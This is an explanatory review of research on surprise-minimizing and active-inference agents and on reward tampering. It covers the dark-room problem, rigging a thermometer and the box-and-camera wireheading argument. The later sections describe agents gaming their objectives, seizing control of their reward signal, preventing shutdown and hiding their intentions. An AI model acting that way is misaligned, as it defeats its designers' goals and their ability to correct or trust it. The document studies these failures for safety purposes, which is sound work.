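r(s_t) = log p_θ(s_t)

Here p_θ is a probability density that the program has fitted to the states the agent visited earlier in the same episode (one run of the game). The reward is minus the surprise of the new state. The program then adds that state to the record and refits the density. Since the record normally starts afresh with each episode, the agent has no built-in preferences, unlike a typical active-inference agent, and comes to favor states like those it has already visited.

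The agent also receives the parameters θ and the time t, so it can account for how its actions will change the density. It can therefore do something unfamiliar now to make later states more predictable. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that builds a shelter in changeable weather. The inside of the shelter is new at first but soon becomes much more predictable than the weather.

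In Tetris, the agent played on a board 4 cells wide and 10 high, with pieces made of three squares. The density was the proportion of past steps at which each cell had been full. If a cell has been empty 90% of the time, finding it empty again gives a reward of ln 0.9, or −0.11, and finding it full gives ln 0.1, or −2.30. The reward for the whole board is the sum over its 40 cells. A growing stack keeps filling cells that are usually empty, which lowers the reward, so the agent does better by clearing rows.

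After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and did not lose, matching an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse.

The method also worked in two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, where the agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated two-legged robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff it was sliding towards, and to stay on a pedestal while boxes hit it. Novelty-seeking robots jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal. On a treadmill, the surprise-minimizing robot learned to jump forward, but it walked well only when it also got a bonus for novelty.

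Berseth and colleagues also gave the agent a goal by filling its record in advance. When they started the Tetris record with a checkerboard pattern, the agent arranged its blocks to imitate it. The agent treated the pattern like any other familiar state, even though it was familiar only because the researchers had put it in the record.

### Why the world has to be unstable

All these tasks take place in worlds that get messier if the agent does nothing. Tetris pieces keep falling and monsters keep firing, so the agent needs skill to keep things familiar. In a world that doesn't change on its own, the agent can get a high reward by standing still.

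To measure this, Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of the states that three kinds of agent visited: a surprise minimizer, a novelty seeker and an agent acting at random. They subtracted the random agent's entropy from each of the other two and added the differences together. A negative sum is meant to indicate an unstable world. These are some of their results:

| Game | Surprise minimizer minus random | Novelty seeker minus random | Sum |
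|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | −56.9 | 11.3 | −45.6 |
| Doom (*DefendTheLine*) | −43.1 | −0.3 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | −11.9 | 1.5 | −10.4 |
| River Raid | 5.8 | −5.5 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | −26.5 | 30.8 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | −2.9 | 17.2 | 14.3 |

In *Berzerk*, acting at random produces about as little entropy as trying to minimize it, so a surprise minimizer has little to learn. In *DefendTheLine*, seeking novelty doesn't make the game more chaotic, but minimizing surprise makes it much less so. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do well in games like *DefendTheLine* and badly in most Atari games.

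The sum is a rough measure, though. In Gravitar the surprise minimizer lowered entropy by more than it did in Tetris, and the sum is positive only because the novelty seeker raised entropy by even more. A large negative number doesn't guarantee admirable play either. In Assault, which has the largest gap in the table, the surprise minimizer hid on the left of the screen, although it was also good at shooting ships.

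An appendix describes behavior that is closer to the dark room. In Doom, agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible because a new episode put them back in a familiar starting scene, so Berseth and colleagues had to make them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, agents piled pieces into a single tower to lose quickly. Every step in Tetris gives a reward of zero or less, so a shorter game also leaves less time to accumulate negative reward. The researchers fixed this by clearing the board after a loss but letting the episode and its record of past states continue, which left the agent with little choice but to learn to clear rows.

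So the agents played Tetris well after the experimenters had removed an easier way to avoid surprise, which the agents used when it was available. The robot results depend less on removing such an option. When episodes had a fixed length, so that a fall could not end them early, the robots on the cliff and the pedestal still learned to fall less often.

Another test in the same paper is relevant to the argument that long-run minimization makes agents curious. Enemies chase the agent through a haunted house with a safe room at the far end, and the doors leading to it change position in every episode. On its own, the surprise minimizer didn't explore enough to find the safe room. With an added bonus for visiting new places, it learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early on in return for much less later. This supports the idea that leaving a familiar place can lower surprise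 in the long run, but the curiosity that led the agent to discover this had to come from a separate reward. The result shows that trying to minimize future surprise isn't always enough to make an agent explore, though it doesn't contradict Seth and colleagues, because SMiRL agents don't calculate expected free energy.

### Two rooms

In theory, SMiRL applies to an agent that can observe the full state of its world, so looking away would change nothing. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which Berseth also co-wrote, tested what happens when the agent can see only part of its world.

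The TwoRoom environment is a grid of 5 by 5 cells. A wall separates an empty room from a busy room where two particles bounce around. The agent sees only the 3 by 3 cells around it. It can move, do nothing, or tag a particle in view, which stops it permanently. Each episode lasts 100 steps. A larger version has 15 by 15 cells, a 5 by 5 view and five particles.

Rhinehart and colleagues trained agents on several objectives, three of which matter most here. The SMiRL agent treated its current view as the whole state, so it minimized surprise about observations. Another agent maximized information gain, which is how much each new observation shifts its belief about the hidden state from its prediction. The third, IC2, aimed to minimize the entropy of its latent-state visits.

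A latent state is the agent's internal description of the world, including things it can't currently see. A neural network learns to infer a probability distribution over latent states from the images and actions so far. Averaging these distributions over the episode shows how often the agent believes the world has been in each latent state. The entropy of that average is low only if the agent is confident about the state of the world and the state rarely changes.

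A simpler case shows why these objectives lead to different behavior. Suppose there is one particle, which jumps at every step to one of four cells at random. Ignoring the agent's own movements and the time it takes to reach the particle, the values are:

| What the agent does | Entropy of observations | Information gain per step | Entropy of latent-state visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides in the empty room | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
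| Watches the particle | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Stops the particle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a particle moves among four cells, and an agent can watch it, hide from it, or stop it. An agent that minimizes the entropy of its observations does equally well by hiding or by stopping the particle, and hiding is easier. An agent that maximizes information gain should watch, and it has a reason not to stop the particle, since a still particle provides no more information. An agent that minimizes the entropy of latent-state visits has to stop the particle, because hiding leaves it unsure which cell the particle is in, and watching doesn't keep the particle from visiting all four cells over time.

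The trained agents mostly behaved this way. The table below gives the average shares of particles that each agent had stopped and had in view in the small and large versions. The scripted agent knew where all the particles were and went to stop the nearest one.

| Agent | Stopped, small | In view, small | Stopped, large | In view, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation surprise (SMiRL) | 25% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
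| Information gain | 0% | 55% | 26% | 23% |
| Latent-state visits (IC2) | 95% | 66% | 58% | 46% |
| Random actions | 61% | 28% | 27% | 14% |
| Scripted | 98% | 91% | 89% | 46% |

Rhinehart and colleagues describe the SMiRL agent as often hiding in the empty room. The results modestly support this. It stopped less than half as many particles as an agent acting at random, but in the small version it saw them about as often. In the large version it saw them less often, at 9% against 14%. The information-seeking agent watched the particles and, in the small version, left them all moving.

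The results were similar in a Doom scenario where monsters approach from all sides and the agent can turn and shoot but not walk away. The IC2 agent killed an average of 28.2 monsters per episode, about the same as an agent trained on the game's real reward. The SMiRL agent killed 7.6, fewer than the 14.2 killed by taking random actions. The information-seeking agent killed 0.2, because it turned until a monster was close and then kept it in view.

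The change from observations to latent states is only part of the explanation for IC2's success. The reward that Rhinehart and colleagues used in practice was

r = E[log q̄(z) − log q(z)]

where q(z) is the agent's current belief about the latent state z, q̄(z) is the average of its beliefs over the episode so far, and E is an average under q. The log q̄ term rewards beliefs that fit the episode so far. The −log q term rewards uncertainty, and they included it to encourage exploration.

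In the four-cell example, this formula gives the hiding agent a reward of 0, because its belief is always spread evenly over the four cells and so equals its average. Stopping the particle also earns 0, the maximum, so the formula by itself doesn't rule out hiding. The log q̄ term alone does favor stopping the particle, with a reward of 0 versus −1.39 for hiding. But agents trained on that term alone stopped only 50% of particles in the small version, and in the large version they stopped none and almost never saw one. An objective that favors going out apparently helps little if the agent doesn't explore enough to find the particles.

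The agent's model also has to represent the particles, because an agent that has never come across a particle isn't uncertain about where it is. Rhinehart and colleagues note that without a model of the moving objects, an agent might choose not to move at all, and they trained a separate exploring agent to collect data wherever the model predicted poorly. A similar problem may explain why, in the small version, an agent rewarded only for being certain had the particles in view just 1% of the time, when it should have kept track of them. Perhaps its model understated the uncertainty about things out of sight, though the researchers did not test this.

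When IC2 works, the agent controls its environment instead of hiding, which creates other dangers. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that robots with objectives of this kind might learn to trap or disable one another, and might trap or destroy living things, because a trapped animal is easier to predict than a free one. None of their agents could alter its camera, so the experiment compares hiding, watching and acting, but not tampering.

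### Agents that adjust what they seek

SMiRL agents do well in unstable worlds and novelty seekers do well in stable ones, so a designer has to know in advance which kind of world the agent will face. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2024 by Adriana Hugessen and colleagues, again including Berseth, describes an agent that makes this choice itself. The agent tries both minimizing and maximizing surprise, and comes to favor whichever gives it more control over the entropy of its surroundings. It learned useful behavior in both chaotic and quiet environments, whereas agents with only one of the two objectives did well in only one kind.

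This should make a dark room less attractive, since an agent in a quiet place can usually change entropy more by exploring than by sitting still. But entropy is still a property of what the agent experiences, so the agent might gain as much apparent control by switching on a screen of random patterns as by learning a skill.

In 2025, Dongmin Kim and colleagues returned to the idea of learning preferences from experience, in *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*. Their self-prior is a probability density that an active-inference agent learns from its past sensations, including touch and vision, and uses as a standard for what it should sense now. In simulation, an agent with no external reward spontaneously reached towards a tactile stimulus on its body. Kim and colleagues compare this to how infants reach for things that touch them.

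Both the self-prior and SMiRL make familiarity a goal, so a designer doesn't have to choose one for the agent. But whether a dark room appeals to the agent then depends on its history. An agent that had spent its early life among moving objects would presumably find the room strange and leave, while one that had known only the dark would have learned to prefer it.

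## When expectations act as goals: the cost of rigging a sensor

The usual answer to the dark-room problem is that a creature that expects food and warmth would find an empty room surprising. But signals of food and warmth faked by a device would not surprise it, just as someone who expects a thermometer to read "warm" would not be surprised by a "warm" reading caused by a hand on the bulb.

Active-inference agents rank plans by expected free energy, which rewards gaining information as well as satisfying preferences. A thermometer held in someone's hand provides almost no information about the room's temperature. That loss of information may deter an agent from rigging the sensor, depending on how strong its preferences are and whether they are about the reading or the room.

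### Two formulas for expected free energy

To score a plan, an agent predicts what state the world would be in, q(s), and what it would observe, q(o). Its preferences are a separate distribution, C(o), which gives high probability to the observations it is aiming for. The most common formula for expected free energy, G, is

G = −E[D[q(s|o) ‖ q(s)]] − E[ln C(o)]

where E is an average over the observations the agent predicts, and a lower score is better. The first term is minus the expected information gain, with q(s|o) as the belief the agent would hold after seeing o. In the second term, −ln C(o) is the surprise of an observation under the agent's preferences, so plans that lead to preferred observations score better.

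Another formula splits the same quantity differently:

G = D[q(o) ‖ C(o)] + E[H[q(o|s)]]

The first term is risk, the mismatch between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. The second is ambiguity, the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew the state.

In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) find four formulas in the literature and no clear statement of which is the basic one. They prove that the two above are equal. They also note that papers often write P(o) both for an agent's preferences and for the probability its model gives to an observation, although the preferences usually stay fixed while the model's probabilities change as the agent learns. Someone in the cold room can be sure that the thermometer will read "cold" while their preferences give "cold" a probability of 0.05, and the surprise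 under their preferences is what drives them to act.

The second formula shows more clearly that the agent is trying to match a distribution. If its preferences give "warm" a probability of 0.95, a thermometer that reads "warm" every time does so slightly too often. But the formula's measure of ambiguity doesn't distinguish a perfect thermometer from one stuck on "warm". Both have zero ambiguity, because the state of the room determines the perfect thermometer's reading and the stuck one's reading never changes.

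### A fire or a hand on the bulb

Suppose a room is either warm or cold, and its thermometer is accurate unless somebody rigs it to always read "warm". If the agent lights a fire, the room will be warm with probability 0.9. Without a fire, the probability is 0.2. The agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.95 to the reading "warm", and the agent knows all these numbers.

The fire has a 0.9 probability of producing a "warm" reading. If it fails, the agent will see "cold", which is highly surprising under its preferences. The average surprise under those preferences is −0.9 ln 0.95 − 0.1 ln 0.05, or 0.346. Rigging the thermometer guarantees "warm", so the surprise is only −ln 0.95, or 0.051. An agent that cared only about preferred observations would therefore rig the thermometer.

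Information gain reverses this. After lighting the fire, the agent is 90% sure that the room is warm. An accurate thermometer will remove the remaining doubt, a gain of 0.325 nats (the entropy of a 90–10 split), while a rigged one will remove none.

| Plan | Chance of "warm" reading | Chance of warm room | Cost under preferences | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
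| Wait | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.407 | 0.500 | 1.906 |
| Light a fire | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.346 | 0.325 | 0.021 |
| Rig the thermometer | 1 | 0.2 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.051 |

The agent now prefers the fire, which scores 0.021 against 0.051 for the rigged thermometer (lower is better). It could instead make the thermometer read "warm" at random 95% of the time, which would match its preferences exactly and reduce risk to 0. But the reading would be uncertain even to someone who knew the state of the room, and that ambiguity would add 0.199, making this option worse than either of the others.

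The fire's lead is small, and it disappears if the agent prefers "warm" more strongly. When the preferred probability of "warm" is 0.999, rigging scores 0.001 and the fire scores 0.367, where lower is better. The fire does worse mostly because a "cold" reading is now so undesirable that a 10% chance of one outweighs the information gained. The agent switches from the fire to rigging at a preferred probability of about 0.963.

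The point at which the agent switches to rigging depends on how reliable the fire is. If the fire works half the time, the agent prefers to rig once the preferred probability passes 0.8. If it works 99% of the time, the threshold is 0.996. If the fire were certain to work, the two plans would score the same, since both would guarantee a "warm" reading and neither would tell the agent anything new. The agent would then have no reason within expected free energy to prefer the fire, and holding the bulb takes less work.

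The same tie appears later if the agent lights the fire, finds that it has worked and knows that the room will stay warm. After that, an unrigged thermometer gives the agent no new information. Curiosity gives the agent a reason not to rig the thermometer only while the agent is unsure about the room's temperature.

### Stronger preferences leave less room for curiosity

Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives a formula that explains the switch. A designer can turn a reward R(o) into a preference by making C(o) proportional to e^(λR(o)), where a larger λ makes the preference sharper. The agent then ranks plans by

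expected reward + (1/λ) × expected information gain

so sharpening the preference reduces the weight of information.

If "warm" has a reward of 1 and "cold" a reward of 0, rigging earns 1 and the fire earns 0.9 on average, so rigging leads by 0.1 before the agent counts information. At a preferred probability of 0.95, λ is 2.94 and the fire's information adds 0.110, so the fire scores slightly higher than rigging. At 0.999, λ is 6.91 and the information adds only 0.047, so rigging still scores higher.

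Wei worries about a different failure, in which an agent keeps collecting information and neglects its task. To avoid this, Wei assumes the agent's preferences are so strong that the gain in reward outweighs the loss of information. This is sensible if the reward tracks the task. But if the agent's preferences are about sensor readings and it can reach its sensors, strengthening those preferences to keep it on task also pushes it towards rigging the sensors.

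As preferences become infinitely sharp, information stops mattering altogether. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) concludes that, in this limit, an agent with exact inference and a known model of how its world changes maximizes reward one step ahead, and that a version which plans recursively does so over any finite number of steps. If such an agent had preferences about readings, it would be in much the same position as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent, which uses the delusion box once it is confident enough that the box exists.

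In some models, information gain can't influence the choice even when preferences are weak. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) examines linear models with bell-shaped noise. If the amount of noise is fixed, every plan offers the same information, so the information term drops out of the comparison. An agent with such a model can't represent that gripping the bulb makes the thermometer less informative. It would compare the fire and the hand only by the readings it expected from them.

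### Does curiosity follow from minimizing surprise?

The agent chooses the fire at 0.95 only because of information gain, so it matters whether a surprise minimizer has to value information. Friston and others have argued that it does. They reason that an agent that minimizes free energy must expect to go on doing so, since otherwise it would choose plans that raised its free energy. It can't yet know what it will observe, so it has to minimize the free energy it expects, and expected free energy includes information gain.

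Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept most of this reasoning but deny that it leads to expected free energy. They start from ordinary free energy and extend it to a future observation, changing as little as possible. The result, which they call the free energy of the future, differs from expected free energy in one place:

Free energy of the future = E[ln q(s|o) − ln p̃(o, s)]

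Expected free energy = E[ln q(s) − ln p̃(o, s)]

Here p̃(o, s) is the agent's model with its preferences built in. The first formula uses the belief the agent would have after the observation, as ordinary free energy does, and the second uses the belief it has beforehand. They differ by exactly the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that information gain is in expected free energy "by construction", because one way to derive expected free energy is to subtract information gain from the free energy of the future.

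They also show that the free energy of the future is never smaller than the expected surprise of future observations, so lowering it limits surprise, just as lowering ordinary free energy does. Expected free energy, however, is usually below expected surprise, and an agent can reduce it by collecting more information without making its observations any less surprising.

If the agent's inference is exact and its preferences are about readings, the free energy of the future equals the expected surprise under those preferences. In the cold-room example, this was 0.346 for the fire and 0.051 for rigging the thermometer, so an agent that minimized only expected surprise would rig it even at a preference of 0.95.

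*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) had already questioned the link on other grounds. It uses a version of expected free energy without separate preferences, which equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the information gain. Minimizing this is the same as maximizing information gain only if inference is exact and the plan fully determines what the agent will observe. In the cold room, the entropy of the reading after a fire cancels the information the reading provides, so the fire and the rigged thermometer both score 0.

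Millidge and colleagues proposed a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between what the agent predicts, states and observations together, and what it would like to happen. This measure keeps the information term and has a clearer motivation. It gives the fire and the stuck thermometer the same scores as before, but it drops the penalty for ambiguity, which gives the agent another way to cheat. A random number generator tuned to the agent's preferences would get a perfect score. For example, the thermometer that reads "warm" at random 95% of the time now scores 0, which beats the fire's 0.021.

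Defenders of expected free energy have replied in two main ways. One is to derive it from physics. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) define a "precise" agent as one that responds deterministically to its environment. They argue that people are precise agents because human behavior happens at a scale where classical mechanics applies. From this they prove that more probable courses of action have lower expected free energy, expressed as risk plus ambiguity. If so, nobody has to add curiosity as a separate assumption. Similarly, *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) treats expected free energy as a fairly universal objective that identifies an agent's most likely path.

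Wei regards it as an open question whether real environments satisfy the assumption about precise agents. Even if they do, the proof gives little reason to expect that agents won't tamper with their sensors. It defines an agent's preferences as the probabilities of the paths that the agent and its surroundings tend to follow. Under this definition, a creature that habitually held thermometers in its hand would count as preferring cold rooms with rigged thermometers. The proof describes how agents of any kind behave, but it doesn't establish which preferences they have.

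The other reply keeps ordinary free energy as the only objective and changes the agent's model. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) adds "epistemic priors" to the model. These give extra probability to plans that could lead to many different states, to states that produce clear observations, and to observations that would help the agent learn about fixed but unknown features of its world. Minimizing ordinary free energy under the enlarged model then amounts to minimizing expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs.

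Nuijten and colleagues tested this in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of its two arms. A cue in the opposite direction from the arms shows which arm holds the reward. Over 200 episodes, agents with the epistemic priors visited the cue every time and always found the reward. Agents without them never visited the cue and found the reward 48% of the time. A third group also lacked the epistemic priors but had a correction that stopped them from planning as if chance outcomes would favor them. They never visited the cue either, and found the reward 52% of the time.

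The result answers the complaint that planning needs a different objective from perception, but it does less to answer Millidge and colleagues' main point. The agents looked for information only when the researchers gave them priors that favor it, so the curiosity is still an addition, now made to the model instead of the objective. The more recent *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) also keeps the objective unchanged and adds epistemic priors, including ones for learning how the world changes from one state to the next.

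So surprise minimization by itself probably doesn't imply curiosity, at least in the step-by-step models that most simulations use. Millidge and colleagues allow that a deeper connection may exist in the continuous-time version of the theory. An agent that has an information term will behave the same way wherever the term came from. But anyone arguing that surprise minimizers in general would leave their sensors alone can't assume that they are all curious.

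### Wanting a warm room

The agent in these calculations wants a "warm" reading. It could instead want a warm room. Its preferences would then be about the hidden state, C(s), and its score would be

G = D[q(s) ‖ C(s)] + E[H[q(o|s)]]

Now the agent compares the room it predicts with the room it prefers. If it prefers a warm room with probability 0.999, the mismatch with the fire is 0.367, the same as before. The mismatch with rigging the sensor is 5.03, because the agent predicts an 80% chance that the room will still be cold.

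| What the agent prefers | Cost of the fire | Cost of rigging |
|---|---|---|
| "Warm" reading, probability 0.95 | 0.021 | 0.051 |
| "Warm" reading, probability 0.999 | 0.367 | 0.001 |
| Warm room, probability 0.999 | 0.367 | 5.03 |

Strengthening the preference now increases the fire's advantage. This is a much better defense than curiosity, and it works even if the fire is unreliable, as long as the fire is more likely than waiting to produce a warm room.

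Researchers use both kinds of preference. Wei calls preferences over observations the most popular choice, while *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes an agent that compares predicted states with preferred ones. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* treats the choice between them as a convention. The choice makes no difference to that paper's results, but it may determine what an agent does when it can reach its own sensors.

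Champion and colleagues show that a preference about observations can't always be converted into a preference about the states that cause them. Suppose a thermometer gives the correct reading 60% of the time and the agent prefers to see "warm" 80% of the time. No preference about the room matches this, because even a room that is certainly warm would produce a "warm" reading only 60% of the time. Solving the equations gives a preferred probability of 2 for a warm room and −1 for a cold one.

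A model that includes rigging has the opposite problem, because too many preferences about the world fit the same preference about readings. In such a model, the room can be warm or cold and the thermometer rigged or unrigged, and every combination except a cold room with an unrigged thermometer produces a "warm" reading. A preference for "warm" readings 95% of the time gives that combination a probability of 0.05, but it doesn't specify how to divide the remaining 0.95 among the other three, which include a cold room with a rigged thermometer.

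Champion and colleagues also note that the known justification for expected free energy covers the formula with preferences over states. Nobody has given an equally good one for the formula with preferences over observations, although its value is never larger than that of the state formula when both use the same account of how states produce observations. A plan can therefore look excellent when judged by its observations even though it leads to terrible states. Anyone who uses the derivation of expected free energy to defend active-inference agents should probably be defending agents with preferences over states.

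A preference about states deters the agent from rigging the thermometer only if the agent's model represents what rigging does. Suppose the agent believes that the thermometer is always accurate, and has noticed that the reading turns "warm" whenever it grips the bulb. The simplest explanation is that gripping the bulb warms the room. The agent then predicts a warm room with certainty, and the cost of gripping the bulb is 0.001. It would rig the thermometer, believing that it was warming the room. Hibbard's proposal to define utility on a learned model of the world depends on the same condition.

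The formula also gives an agent that lights the fire no reason to leave the thermometer alone. If the agent rigged the thermometer too, it would still score 0.367, because a stuck thermometer has no ambiguity. Da Costa and colleagues describe reducing ambiguity as looking where observations will reveal what is going on, like someone searching for lost keys under a streetlight. That is often right, but an observation that never varies has no ambiguity only because it is perfectly predictable, and it reveals nothing.

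The agent has a reason to keep the thermometer accurate because it can react to the reading. If the fire fails and the agent sees "cold", it can light another fire, which raises the chance of a warm room from 0.9 to 0.99. With a rigged thermometer, it would never find out that the fire had failed. This reason applies only to an agent that considers its future reactions when it plans. The standard method doesn't, because it scores fixed sequences of actions.

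Nuijten and colleagues measured this difference in another maze, where an agent could take a safe reward of 0.33 or try for a reward of 1. To get the larger reward reliably, it had to visit a cue that showed which of two goals was correct, then adjust its moves to wherever it ended up. Agents using standard planning with expected free energy visited the cue in 66% of episodes, while agents using the two methods that let them anticipate their own reactions visited it in every episode. By the same reasoning, an agent that plans with fixed sequences of actions would tend to undervalue an accurate sensor even if its goal were about the world.

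### Preferences that change

All these calculations hold the agent's preferences fixed, as active-inference models usually do. If experience updated them, they would drift towards whatever the agent encountered, like those of the person who learns to expect a fever. Suppose an agent stores its preference as a tally of 95 "warm" readings and 5 "cold" ones, and adds every new reading. After 900 "cold" readings, its preferred probability of "warm" has fallen from 0.95 to 0.095, and it no longer has any reason to light a fire.

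Drift in the other direction can encourage tampering. After 35 "warm" readings in a row, perhaps over a mild summer, the same agent's preference passes 0.963, and it would now rather rig the thermometer than light the fire. Each rigged reading is then counted as another "warm", which strengthens the preference that led the agent to rig it.

Layered preferences are a better answer to drift than innate expectations of the kind Sims describes, because people don't seem to have a settled list of preferences. They are often unsure what they want, and they acquire and lose tastes. The deepest preferences, such as the expectation of a certain body temperature, hardly change, while those closer to the senses adjust quickly and work more like beliefs. On this view, a person can have a fixed preference for staying warm but not for fires, coats or winters abroad. Van de Cruys and colleagues' account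 of precision has much the same structure.

Layers deal well with drift. They do less about faking, because a fixed preference for a signal of warmth is as easy to satisfy with a fake signal as a flexible one. If the deep layers do protect an animal, it may be because they depend on many signals at once. Suppose the agent in the cold room can also feel the air on its skin, and prefers both the thermometer and its skin to register "warm" with probability 0.999. Rigging the thermometer alone now costs 5.03, since its skin will probably go on registering "cold". The fire costs 1.06. Rigging both would cost only 0.002, so the protection lasts as long as one of the signals is out of the agent's reach. (Faking the signals of a living body has other costs, which come from what happens to the body.)

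Having several competing goals might help in a similar way. Someone who wants a "warm" reading may also want a visitor to say that the room is comfortable, and holding the bulb doesn't warm the visitor. Neither goal is strictly about the temperature of the room, but lighting a fire is the easiest way to satisfy both. People's inconsistency about their goals could plausibly be useful for this reason, though nobody seems to have tested the idea in an active-inference agent, and it would fail if the visitor called a cold room comfortable out of politeness. The explanation may also be more complicated than necessary. Many people would say that they just want the room to be warm, which is a preference about states, and would feel cheated by a thermometer that was wrong.

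### A missing experiment

No published simulation appears to let an active-inference agent rig its own sensor. The 2020 synthesis by Da Costa and colleagues lists simulations of addictive choices, hallucinations and agents that alter their surroundings, but none of sensor rigging. The closest demonstration, *AIXIjs* (2017), uses a reinforcement learner. Its agent moves around a grid where one tile lets it modify its sensors so that every later observation carries the largest reward the software can handle, about 10^16, which is far more than it can get by ordinary means. This illustrates why a reward maximizer would choose to wirehead, but the agent lacks the information term that favors the fire in the cold room.

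The missing experiment would be fairly easy to set up. Researchers could add to the T-shaped maze a switch that makes the reward signal appear in whichever arm the agent enters. They could then vary how sharp the agent's preferences are, and whether they are about the signal or about being in the correct arm. If the arithmetic for the cold room carries over, agents with preferences about the signal should start to use the switch once those preferences are sharp enough, and agents with preferences about the correct arm should ignore it. The result is harder to predict when the agent has to learn its model from experience. The arithmetic applies to an agent that knows the switch changes only the signal, and an agent that had learned about the maze through that signal might conclude that the switch moves the reward.

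## Wireheading in reinforcement learners

Unlike the agent in the cold room, which already knew what rigging the thermometer would do, a reinforcement learner usually has to work out what its reward depends on. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent trying to work this out would end up taking control of the reward signal. Their argument fills a gap in Ring and Orseau's, which starts with an agent that is already sufficiently confident that the delusion box exists.

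### The box and the camera

Their main example is a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number from the image and passes it to the agent as its reward. The box is always right, so the designers don't have to work out how to measure what people want. They hope the agent will learn to improve the world.

Two explanations fit the agent's past rewards equally well. The reward may be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter describe how the agent could test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the paper, which refutes the first explanation, and from then on the agent tries to maximize the number the camera sees. No such test could refute the second explanation,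 because every reward the agent gets comes through the camera.

Cohen went through the argument's six assumptions in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Someone who starts a new video game has to guess what earns points before they can play well.
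2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will run a test when the answer could be worth enough.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the box explanation.
4. Testing is cheap.
5. The agent has enough options that some course of action would give it secure control of its reward, even against human opposition.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat a weaker opponent at any game it is possible to win.

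The first four are enough to make the agent tamper, and the last two are about whether it can get away with it.

A small calculation shows how the assumptions about planning, bias and cost depend on one another. Suppose the box reads 0.6 and the agent gives the camera explanation a probability of p. It holds up a card that reads 1. If the camera explanation is right, the agent gains 0.4 on this step and on every later one. If the box explanation is right, suppose the test wastes one step and costs the agent 0.6. Over N steps, the test is worth running if

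0.4 · N · p > 0.6 · (1 − p)

To run the test, the agent needs to look only two steps ahead if p is one half, but about 1,500 if p is one in a thousand. An agent that looks five steps ahead would run the test only if p were above 23%, and Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave the way the argument predicts.

The assumption about bias is probably the easiest to dispute. Cohen thinks it fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler idea than "I am on a planet where a computer is simulating a chess game and rewards me when it registers a win". Such a program would never test the second idea, and it is hard to see how it could using only chess moves. But an agent with a general job already has to understand cameras and computers, so the camera explanation adds little complexity to its model.

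The designers could try to teach the agent the difference by holding paper in front of the camera themselves and pressing a button that marks the reward as invalid. But the agent's experience would then also fit the explanation that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Cohen thinks interventions like this might eventually make the camera explanation too complicated for the agent to consider, and would like someone to study whether they do.

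Another possible defense is to make the agent cautious. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that judges each plan by its worst result across the most probable models of the world. A "95% pessimistic" agent considers enough models to cover more than 95% of its belief. Suppose it gives the camera explanation 90% and the box explanation 10%, so it has to consider both. Holding up the card earns 1 under the camera explanation but only 0.6 under the box explanation, while improving the world until the box reads 0.9 earns 0.9 under either. The agent therefore improves the world. If its belief in the box explanation fell to 3%, the camera explanation alone would cover 97% of its belief, and it would hold up the card.

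Cohen and Hutter also prove that, given an assumption about the agent's models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause a kind of event that has never happened before. Blocking the camera would be such an event. The agent still learns to do at least as well as a human mentor, whom it asks for help less and less often. But the exact version takes too much computation to run, and an agent that avoids everything unprecedented will also miss some good ideas.

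The last two assumptions produce the more alarming conclusions. If the agent just held up a card, people would notice and switch it off, so it would do better to prevent them from doing so. Cohen argues that it would also keep looking for ways to make its reward more secure, because some risk always remains, such as an asteroid hitting the camera. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the prospect of tampering later would give an agent a reason to protect itself and hide its intentions now. If so, good behavior by a capable reward maximizer would be weak evidence that it has no interest in tampering.

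### Tampering with the function or with its inputs

The agent could also change the program that computes its reward and leave the camera alone. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* separates these two kinds of tampering, which have different remedies. It illustrates both with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area.

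In the first version, the agent can tamper with its reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a reward. The function initially rewards rocks by mistake, but visiting the user corrects it. Two other tiles switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and 1. An ordinary reward maximizer sets both rewards to 1 and collects everything. Some versions of Super Mario have a real-world equivalent, a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent might be able to use it to set its own score.

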